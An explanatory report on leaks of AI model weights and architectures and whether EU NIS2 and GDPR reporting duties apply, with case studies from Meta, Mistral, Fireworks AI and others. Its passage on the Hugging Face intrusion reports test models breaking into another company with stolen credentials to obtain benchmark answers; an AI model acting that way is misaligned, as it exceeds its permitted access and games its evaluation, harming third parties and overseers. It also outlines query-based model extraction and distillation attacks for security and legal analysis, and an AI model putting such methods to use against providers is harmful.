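# Reporting leaks of AI model weights and architectures under NIS2 and the GDPR

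## What are model weights and architectures, and how do they leak?

A modern AI model's abilities come mostly from numbers set during training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Many developers keep the weights and the model's design, or architecture, secret and sell only the model's answers. If either leaks, European Union law may require the developer to notify a public authority, and in some cases its customers or the people whose data the model contains. The main duties come from NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its general law on personal data. Neither law mentions model weights, and whether a leak triggers either one depends heavily on what leaked and how.

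### What there is to leak

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which mostly multiply them by large tables of weights. The model then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores fit the training text well.

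The architecture is the model's design, which covers how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Engineers choose it before training, and it doesn't include the learned weights. The training code is the software that prepares the data and runs the training. Many developers also hold fine-tuned variants, which are versions of a model trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as for programming or for one customer's documents. A variant can be a complete second set of weights or a small file of adjustments that works only with the base model.

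A thief who takes a model's weights has most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, names only two other things the thief needs. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can fine-tune it for other purposes.

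Someone who has only the architecture or the training code must still pay for a training run, and RAND cited costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A leaked design can still be a serious loss. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers techniques and design know-how, including architectures and training methods but not weights. It argues that a stolen method can improve every model its holder trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file lets its holder use only one model. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building models, though not a working model. Using that advantage takes chips, data and engineers,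 but a holder without them could still sell the method to someone better equipped.

Model weights also take up far more space than a description of an architecture. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would carry that in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Real models can be larger. The *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for this openly released Chinese model. A commenter there puts its files at 1.54 terabytes, because the model stores its weights at about half a byte each. Those files would take 3.4 hours to transfer over the same connection.

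An architecture, by contrast, fits in a short configuration file. In a Hugging Face copy of an earlier model, Kimi K2, this file has 126 lines, while the weight files are numbered up to 62. Another configuration file on Hugging Face, for example, specifies 61 layers and 8 "experts" (sub-networks that the model switches on as needed) for each token.

RAND thought that the large size of the weights makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. Most uses of a model do not require reading the full file, so a developer can also put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. But size helps only if somebody watches or limits the traffic, because the one-terabyte file can be copied out in under 15 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The architecture lacks these protections because an engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it for their jobs than need to read the weights.

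### How secrets get out

A leak is a loss of confidentiality. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a scheme for describing AI security incidents, follows an international standard in defining confidentiality as keeping information from anyone without authorisation. Under this definition, a leak can be a theft or a careless upload. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of attacking weights, in nine categories. Most of these attacks come from ordinary computer crime and espionage.

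The simplest way to steal weights is to break in and copy the files. An attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password or exploits outdated software, then extends that access until it reaches the weights. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable mentioned by RAND that can give full remote control of a computer. The attacker can also avoid the best-guarded system if a copy of the same file is stored somewhere less secure.

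Insiders already have the access that outsiders must gain. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Leaks through people matter even more for design secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who rated this route highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. Even a loyal employee can give a technique away in a conference talk or a chat at a party, which leaves no trace in server logs.

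A developer also depends on other companies' code and computers. If a software library it uses has been tampered with, the library can run inside the developer's network with whatever permissions it has been given. Developers also often rent computers from a cloud host, and the weights have to be on those machines to run the model. A breach of the host can expose the weights even if the developer's own offices and accounts stay secure. Both companies then have to consider whether they must report the breach, and the developer may learn of it from the host.

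Some leaks involve no attack. A developer may set the wrong permissions on an online storage folder, or push a configuration file to a public code repository by mistake. It may also share weights with a limited group, such as approved researchers or a paying customer, and one recipient may pass them on. Once copies circulate, the developer cannot recall them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

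### Reconstruction through queries

All of these routes end with someone holding a copy of the developer's file or knowing its secret. An outsider can also try to rebuild a model from its answers, using the service as a customer would. *JudgeStealer* (2026) divides such attacks into those that imitate the model's behaviour and those that recover its actual weights or design.

Distillation, which belongs to the first group, means training a new model on another model's answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker who sees only text can do this. The attacker collects questions from public datasets, or writes prompts and follow-ups on a chosen subject. They send these through the API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model, and save the answers. Then they train their own model on the questions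 and answers until it responds much as the original does, and test it on questions it has not seen. In some versions, the new model also writes its own answers and learns to prefer the original's. Liu and colleagues used this method to distill a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, usually with just 1,000 queries. Distillation produces a different model with its own weights and does not move the original files, so it is debatable whether the law should treat it as a leak.

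Distillation is also hard to notice. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query looks plausible by itself, and a suspicious pattern may emerge only over many requests. Besides monitoring traffic, a developer can alter its model's answers so that a copy trained on them learns less, or add a statistical signal that later shows up in the copy. Liu and colleagues tested ten defences and found that their effectiveness varied from one attack to another. An attacker can try to remove the signal by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back, though this can also make the copy worse. A company may therefore suspect distillation for a long time without being able to say when it began, which is awkward under laws that count deadlines from when the company becomes aware of an incident.

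Recovering real weights through queries is far harder. The best-known success is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024), which extracted the last layer of two commercial models. The method uses the linear algebra of a language model's final step, which multiplies a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width, by a table of weights W to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest LLaMA model, for instance, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 columns of W, whatever the prompt.

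Suppose an attacker collects the score lists for many prompts side by side in a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where H contains the model's internal lists for those prompts. The rank of Q, the number of independent directions in it, cannot exceed h and will almost always reach h once the attacker has at least h answers. In practice, rounding errors obscure the rank, so the team looked for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of it lies in each direction. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

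The same calculation gives the attacker W·G, where W is the last layer and G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. The attacker cannot determine G from the answers alone, because a model with W·G as its last layer and suitably adjusted internal lists would give exactly the same scores.

The team knew of no commercial service that returned complete score lists, but OpenAI's API showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. The team used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and measured the difference between each token's score and the reference token's. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the complete list. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

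| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, the team did not run the full extraction on the last three models. At OpenAI's request, it also withheld the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. However, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries.

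The last layer is a small part of a model, about 131 million of 7 billion weights (roughly 2%) in the smallest LLaMA. The team's web explainer, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says the attack probably cannot extend to the whole model because a single non-linear step prevents it from reaching the next layer.

The team had warned the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited queries that combined the bias setting with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting and was not vulnerable.

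Providers have since added further restrictions. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the probability of the token the model produced, and no longer accept a bias. Ellis and colleagues can still estimate the width by feeding the model odd strings of characters that make its next token nearly unpredictable, then sampling repeatedly until the same set of tokens has turned up under many prompts. To estimate the number of layers, they time the responses to very long inputs, since a deeper model takes longer. Across 32 open models, their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right in four cases. Their estimates of depth and total size were off by about half, even for models above three billion parameters.

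The method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack and uses a median of about 400 billion tokens per target. At $1 per million tokens, one approximate number would cost about $400,000. The researchers did not test the method on a live commercial service, and the largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters. An API may therefore still leak the rough dimensions of an architecture, but it does not leak the full weights, so a company that finds its complete weight file online should look for one of the other routes. None of these restrictions stops distillation, which needs only the model's text output.

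### The two laws in outline

Bieringer and colleagues knew of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. In the EU, a company whose model has leaked therefore starts from laws written for other kinds of loss.

NIS2, formally Directive (EU) 2022/2555, concerns the security of the computer systems behind important services, from energy and hospitals to cloud computing. Because it is a directive, each member state had to put its requirements into national law, with a deadline of October 2024, so a company deals with a national statute and a national authority. NIS2 protects systems and the data in them, whatever the data are about, including model weights. A company within its scope must report a significant incident to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority that the state has named. It may also have to inform its customers.

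The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, binds organisations directly in every member state. Its duties cover only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the national data protection authority of a breach unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, the controller must generally also tell the people concerned. A processor, such as a cloud host that handles the data on the controller's behalf, reports to the controller.

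A configuration file that lists a model's layers and widths contains no personal data, so its theft may fall under NIS2 but not under the GDPR. Weights are harder to classify because a model can memorise passages about real people from its training data. An intruder who reaches the weights may well have reached other data on the same systems, such as customers' conversations with the model, which will often be personal data even if the weights are not.

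## Which leaks have happened, and what did the companies disclose?

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, a family of Meta language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta responded that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it would keep sharing the models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to websites, but these did little to stop the copying. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks before the release.

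The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's own models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. He suggested an attribution rather than demanding that the uploader remove the files. No report to an authority is publicly known in either case, and the deadline for putting NIS2 into national law was still months away.

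The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and miqu leaks are consistent with that finding if "theft" means breaking in, because both models seem to have leaked through someone the developer had trusted with the files.

No leading developer is known to have confirmed the theft of a finished model. But in November 2026 Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had gained access to incomplete model weights in some of its customers' accounts.

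### Mistral's code

On 11 and 12 May 2026, tampered versions of Mistral's software development kits appeared on two public download sites. Customers install these kits to connect their own programs to Mistral's models. In an advisory on 12 May, Mistral (2026) traced the problem to an automated worm that had spread from TanStack, a third-party software package that attackers had compromised. The tampered kits stayed online for two to four hours. Some didn't work, but the Python version collected credentials from Linux computers that loaded it.

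Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, two days after the first notice. It had found an affected developer device and no impact on its infrastructure. Most of the advisory consists of instructions for customers on checking for the tampered versions, cleaning their systems and replacing their credentials.

A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed much greater damage, offering about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, 5 gigabytes in all, for $25,000. Mistral's advisory covers only the development kits, so it neither confirms nor refutes this claim. Both accounts could be true, because a developer's computer often has access to the company's code, and an attacker could copy that code without touching the servers that train or run the models. But TeamPCP was trying to make a sale, so its description is weak evidence of what it had.

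The 5-gigabyte archive on offer can't have included the full weights of a large model, though it could easily have included training code and architectures. At one byte per parameter, 5 gigabytes would hold a model of 5 billion parameters and nothing else, while a trillion-parameter model would need 200 times the space. The transfer would also have been hard to detect, since a connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 5 gigabytes in 40 seconds. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so unpublished code may be among its more valuable secrets.

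Code attributed to Mistral came up for sale again in September, but Mistral denied another breach. Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* on 22 September that the code looked much like the material from May. If it was the same code, the sale is consistent with Mistral's denial, because a seller can offer a stolen archive many times. Each new offer can look like a new incident until somebody compares the files.

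Mistral did not mention a report to any authority in its advisory. It may still have made one, since companies and authorities usually keep such reports confidential.

### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks lets businesses run and train open models on its computers, and it has more than 10,000 customers. A developer may therefore learn from a host like Fireworks that its model has leaked.

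On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. It published its first bulletin on 9 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The company disclosed at that point that the intruder had reached settings used in customers' evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, according to the security engineer David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*. These settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored to give the jobs access to other services. Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live traffic.

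The 24 October intrusion began with an attack the day before on a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised job on them. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, as 杨 reports, and saw no further successful break-in to its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

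Fireworks disclosed much more on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It said the intruders had obtained account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, they had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted by Claims Journal.

That report links the incomplete models to the early October intrusion. The evidence on the later intrusion is less specific. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", so some weights may also have been exposed on 24 October.

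Over 31 days, the public account changed from no evidence of access to models to confirmed access. The October bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks published it, since "no evidence" describes only what an investigation has found so far, but a customer could easily have read it as reassurance. A company that has to file an early report with an authority faces the same difficulty, because it must describe the incident before it knows what the intruder took.

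How serious the loss was depends partly on what "incomplete" means. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checkpoint can often run even though training hasn't finished, while a fragment of a weight file usually can't. Both 杨 and Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, describe the weights as unfinished, which suggests they were checkpoints, but 杨 and Stan may be paraphrasing Fireworks.

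Fireworks mentioned only a limited set of accounts, without saying whose models these were. Its business is built on open models, so a typical customer would be fine-tuning a model that anyone can download. Only the changes made by the customer's own training would be secret. Their theft could badly hurt the customer, but it would not give the thief a previously secret frontier model.

The reports also differ on whether the intruders kept copies. Stan writes that they took the weights, while David writes that they gained access to them. Either would be a loss of confidentiality, but someone would need a copy to run the model later.

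### What the customers disclosed

At least three Fireworks customers traced their own incidents to the company. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The table combines his timeline with dates from the other reports and the companies' notices.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials and starts containment |
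| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to access Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and notifies Uber |
| 24 October | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
| 29 October | A tampered extension appears in the marketplace of the coding company Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks notifies Notion, which makes workplace software |
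| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have accessed its customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks widens its account to include datasets and incomplete weights |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with US state attorneys general |
| 13 November | Cursor publishes the results of its investigation |

Notion had used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort conversations for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Greig reports that after the notice of 2 November, Notion disconnected its systems and deleted the data it held at Fireworks. It learned only four days later that its customers' data might be involved. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be attributed, which makes it hard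 to warn the people who wrote them.

According to 杨, Fireworks stressed that its service for running models stores no customer data by default, and that it had no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from that service. The transcripts are hard to reconcile with this statement, but they may have come from the sorting jobs, which would have needed stored data. If so, the promise not to retain live traffic did not cover everything that a customer had sent to Fireworks.

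Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, and used it to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training models. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into other software that Cursor used, and from there into archived code repositories, customer support messages and summaries of some conversations.

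The attacker then used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. On 30 October, Cursor published a warning with instructions for checking a computer and began to notify users and administrators. It sent administrators lists of the exposed keys and asked the services that had issued the keys to cancel them. In an update two weeks later, Cursor wrote that the attacker had not reached its production systems or the code that it ships to users, and that session records had leaked for under 0.05% of users.

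The Uber leak affected people who may never have used an AI product. The intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from cloud storage that Uber had built for Fireworks, the day after Fireworks had started to contain the intrusion. David notes that Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks on 9 October, when it learned of the theft, and filed notices with state attorneys general 32 days later. The published figures total 7,870 people, with 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Stan expects the number to rise, because Uber also notified residents of California and Illinois without giving a count. It is unclear why an AI host had licence data.

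Fireworks reported the intrusions to law enforcement, according to Claims Journal. A police report does not replace a report to a cybersecurity or data protection authority. Uber's filings, the best-documented reports to a regulator in the affair, concern driving licences. No report to an EU authority about the incomplete weights is publicly known.

### Intrusions with no reported loss of weights

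Attackers can also break into an AI company for something other than its models. In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which stores both private and public models. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, within a week of detecting the intrusion. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, and was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data.

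The intruder was a group of OpenAI's models that the company was testing. According to OpenAI's statement, the models had gained access to the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test, ExploitGym. They then broke in to get the solutions, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity from its side, while Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it on its own servers.

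In this incident, the models were searching for test answers, and neither company reported a loss of weights. But an intruder could have access to more than it was searching for, so Hugging Face still had to check which data the stolen credentials gave access to. OpenAI and Anthropic also had intrusions into their own systems in 2026, with no reported loss of weights in either case.

### An insider at Google, and distillation

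In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, the stolen files described the computers that train models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in 2022. Over about a year he took thousands of pages on the chips, networking and software in Google's AI data centres, while building ties with technology companies in China. The public learned of the theft in March 2024, when US prosecutors announced charges. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

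A trial reveals far more detail than a security bulletin, because prosecutors have to prove what the defendant took and that it was secret. It also comes much later. In this case, nearly two years passed between the first copying and the charges, and almost two more before the verdict. The case also supports the view of specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that getting design secrets through people is especially feasible.

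Companies have been more forthcoming about distillation, where they can accuse a competitor without admitting that anyone broke into their systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its Claude models. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. These figures depend on Anthropic's own judgment of which accounts belonged to a distillation campaign and which belonged to ordinary heavy users. The US government issued an advisory on distillation campaigns in September 2026.

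## Which AI companies does NIS2 cover?

NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies to organisations in 18 sectors, and AI development isn't one of them. The directive covers an AI company only if it also provides a listed service, such as renting out computing power. Small companies are mostly exempt. A company that hosts other companies' models is therefore almost certainly in scope if it is large enough, and a lab that sells access to its own model probably is too. A start-up that only licenses its weights may well be out of scope.

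### Sector, size and class

NIS2 normally covers an organisation only if it is of a type listed in one of the directive's two annexes, is at least medium-sized, and provides services or carries out activities in the EU.

Annex I covers energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II covers post, waste, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers and research. Within each sector, the annexes list particular types of organisation. An AI company could fall under Annex I as a provider of cloud computing, data centre or managed services. It could also fall under Annex II as a research organisation or as the provider of a search engine or social network.

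The size test comes from the EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises. A company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet total both exceed €10 million. A start-up with 30 employees, €5 million in annual sales and €200 million from investors in the bank therefore counts as small, even though its weights may be valuable enough to steal.

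The figures normally include those of a parent company and its subsidiaries, so this start-up would probably lose its exemption if a large company bought it. Member states may make an exception for a subsidiary that is independent of its group, particularly in the computer systems it uses and the services it provides.

NIS2 covers some organisations of any size, including telecoms operators and the companies that run the internet's address system. It also covers a small company that is the only provider of an essential service in its country, or whose failure could seriously affect public safety or cause systemic risk. But these exceptions waive only the size test, so the company must still be of a listed type. Most of them also depend on what would happen if a service stopped, so they are poorly suited to a small lab with a dangerous model, where the worry is that someone else will run a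 copy.

NIS2 then sorts the organisations in scope into essential and important entities. *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the upper limits for a medium-sized company as fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The general rule, exceptions aside, is as follows:

| Size of organisation | Type in Annex I | Type in Annex II |
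| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the medium-sized limits | Essential | Important |
| Medium-sized | Important | Important |
| Small | Outside NIS2 | Outside NIS2 |

Essential and important entities must report significant incidents by the same deadlines. They differ mainly in supervision. Authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, but they normally investigate an important one only after something suggests that it has broken the rules. A leak report could prompt such an investigation.

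### Is access to a model a cloud service?

For most AI companies, NIS2 coverage depends on the definition of a cloud computing service. Under Article 6, customers of such a service can remotely reach a pool of computing resources that is scalable, elastic and shareable, and the service allows "on-demand administration" of that pool. The resources may be spread over several locations.

The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, clarify these terms. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own. Under recital 33, computing resources include software, applications and services as well as servers and storage. On-demand administration can mean that customers obtain computing capacity, such as server time, without action by the provider's staff. A pool is elastic if the provider adds and releases resources as demand changes. It is shareable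 if many users share the same equipment but the provider processes each user's work separately.

A host that runs customers' models meets every part of this definition. Its customers choose a model and a type of machine through a website or an API, add capacity when traffic grows, and share the host's computers with other customers. Fireworks AI is one such host, and NIS2 should cover it if it is large enough and offers its services in the EU.

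A lab that sells access to its own model is less clearly a cloud computing provider, though it fits much of the definition. Customers reach the model over the internet, the lab assigns chips to requests as they arrive, and thousands of customers share the same machines while the lab handles each request separately. Recital 33 also lists software as a service as a form of cloud computing, and a hosted model resembles it because customers use a program that stays on the provider's computers.

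The main objection is that a model API doesn't offer customers "on-demand administration". They send and receive text but don't obtain server time or manage any machines, and the lab decides how to run the model. A broad reading would also cover many ordinary websites, which also run software on shared servers for remote users. The EU's legislators listed search engines, online marketplaces and social networks separately from cloud services, which would have been largely unnecessary if remote use of shared software were enough to make a service a cloud service.

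But that objection would also exclude hosted email and accounting programs, whose customers don't manage the servers either, and software as a service plainly counts as cloud computing under the recital. Customers of these programs administer their own accounts by adding users, changing plans and buying more capacity without waiting for the provider's staff. Business customers of a model API typically do the same when they create access keys, choose between models and set spending limits. Some labs also let customers store files, fine-tune a model or reserve capacity, which makes the service even more like a conventional cloud. The legislators also expected new kinds of cloud service to appear (recital 34). A lab with a sizeable API business should therefore assume that it is in scope.

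The case is weaker for a lab that offers only a consumer chatbot, because someone who types questions into an app administers very little. Such a lab might count as a search engine provider. NIS2 takes its definition of a search engine from an earlier regulation, which describes a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers arguably does this, while one that answers only from its weights does not. A chatbot is harder to describe as a social network, because that definition concerns users who communicate with each other. A company that runs a social network and also develops models is in scope because of the network.

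NIS2 applies to legal entities rather than to products. A covered company's security duties extend to the systems it uses for its operations as well as those that serve customers, so they can include a server holding an unreleased model. However, a group may keep its weights in one company and sell access through another. If the company that holds the weights provides no listed service, even to the rest of the group, it may be outside NIS2 although the company selling access is covered. A leak from a covered company must also be serious enough before it has to be reported.

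### Licensed weights and research organisations

A start-up that only licenses its weights isn't a cloud provider under NIS2. It sends customers a file to run on their own computers and doesn't give anyone remote access to a pool of computing resources.

The start-up could become a managed service provider if it also looks after the model for its customers. This category covers installing, operating or maintaining software and other IT systems, through assistance or active administration, on the customer's premises or remotely. A start-up that sends engineers to set up the model in a client's data centre and then keeps it running fits this description. One that only publishes a new version every few months probably doesn't. Whether the start-up must report a leak could therefore depend on the terms of a support contract.

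Owning a data centre doesn't by itself bring a developer into scope. The data centre category covers those who provide data centre services to others, and recital 35 excludes a data centre that a company runs for its own purposes. A lab that trains models on its own chips therefore stays outside this category, but renting spare capacity to other companies could bring it in.

The research category could cover more AI companies. NIS2 defines a research organisation as an entity whose "primary goal" is applied research or experimental development, in order to exploit the results commercially. Many AI labs describe themselves as research companies and spend heavily on developing new models. Under recital 36, commercial exploitation can include developing a product, providing a service or marketing either one. On this reading, a lab that trains models and licenses them is a research organisation.

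The word "primary" is hard to apply. Almost every technology company does research in order to sell something, and if the category included all of them, much of the rest of the list would be redundant. Recital 36 narrows it to entities that devote the essential part of their activities to research. A lab with a large research staff and a few licensing deals comes close to that description. A company with thousands of salespeople, support staff and engineers running a live service fits less well, though it will often be in scope as a cloud provider anyway. A start-up that mainly fine-tunes other developers' open models for clients is less clearly doing research at all.

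A university lab is normally outside the research category because the definition excludes educational institutions, but a member state may include them. States may also set stricter cybersecurity rules than NIS2 requires, so a company outside the directive should still check national law.

### Hospitals and banks with their own models

NIS2 covers a hospital that trains a model to read scans if the hospital is at least medium-sized, because it is a healthcare provider. It doesn't also have to be an AI company or a cloud provider. The hospital must then protect the model's weights as part of its data. NIS2 can therefore cover a modest diagnostic model more clearly than a far more capable one at a lab that only licenses weights.

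Banks are also in Annex I, but they follow a separate EU regulation for the financial sector instead of NIS2's rules on security and incident reporting.

NIS2 may still affect suppliers outside its scope. Organisations in scope must manage the security of their supply chains, and many now send their suppliers long and inconsistent questionnaires, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026). A hospital that licenses a start-up's model may also require the start-up by contract to report leaks. The start-up would then owe that report to the hospital rather than to an authority.

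### Which country's authority is responsible?

In general, an organisation falls under the jurisdiction of every member state where it is established. NIS2 has no general one-stop shop, in which a single national authority deals with a company on behalf of the whole EU, so a research organisation with labs in three member states could have to deal with three authorities.

Article 26 has a different rule for cloud, data centre and managed service providers, and for search engines, online marketplaces and social networks. They fall under the jurisdiction of the member state where they have their main EU establishment, and recital 114 confirms that only one state should have jurisdiction. Most AI companies in scope therefore have something very close to a one-stop shop.

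A company's main establishment is in the EU country where it mostly takes its decisions on managing cybersecurity risks. If it takes them outside the EU, or if no single country can be identified, the main establishment is in the EU country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations. If that can't be determined either, it is in the EU country where the company has the establishment with the most employees. For example, a US lab that takes its security decisions and runs its security operations in California, and has 300 employees in Dublin and 100 in Paris, has its main establishment in Ireland. This is true even if the model weights are on a server in Sweden, because the location of the servers isn't one of the criteria.

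A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers services, and that state then has jurisdiction over the provider. Prices in euros, ordering in a local language or references to customers in the EU can show that the company means to offer its services there. A website that Europeans can open isn't enough to trigger this duty. The representative's written mandate includes incident reporting.

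If the company does not appoint a representative, any state where it provides services may take legal action against it. A state with jurisdiction may also ask another state for help, and that other state may then act within its own territory. Data protection authorities have separate rules on jurisdiction.

### How far have the member states got?

Few member states met the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law, and the directive can't impose duties on a private company until the state responsible for that company has done so. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that only six of the 27 had finished by January 2025. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for a lump sum and daily penalties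 until each country completes its legislation. Some of the other 23 states may also lack complete laws, since the Commission doesn't have to bring every case at once.

The French Senate passed a bill in 2025, which then waited for the National Assembly, according to Carbonnet (2026) in *Attaque contre des frigos de supermarchés*. The Assembly approved it at first reading on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64. LCP, the French parliamentary channel, reports in *Cybersécurité* (2026) that the two chambers must still agree on a common text. It expects the number of organisations with cybersecurity duties to rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. These organisations are to comply in stages, with a target of the end of 2028, according to Musset (2026) in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations*.

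Because of this delay, France had no NIS2 law in force when attackers compromised Mistral's software kits in May 2026. Even if Mistral's API makes it a cloud provider, the fact that it hasn't mentioned reporting the attack to a cybersecurity authority is therefore no sign that it broke NIS2. It might have had duties under older French rules, because the EU's first cybersecurity directive, from 2016, also covered cloud services.

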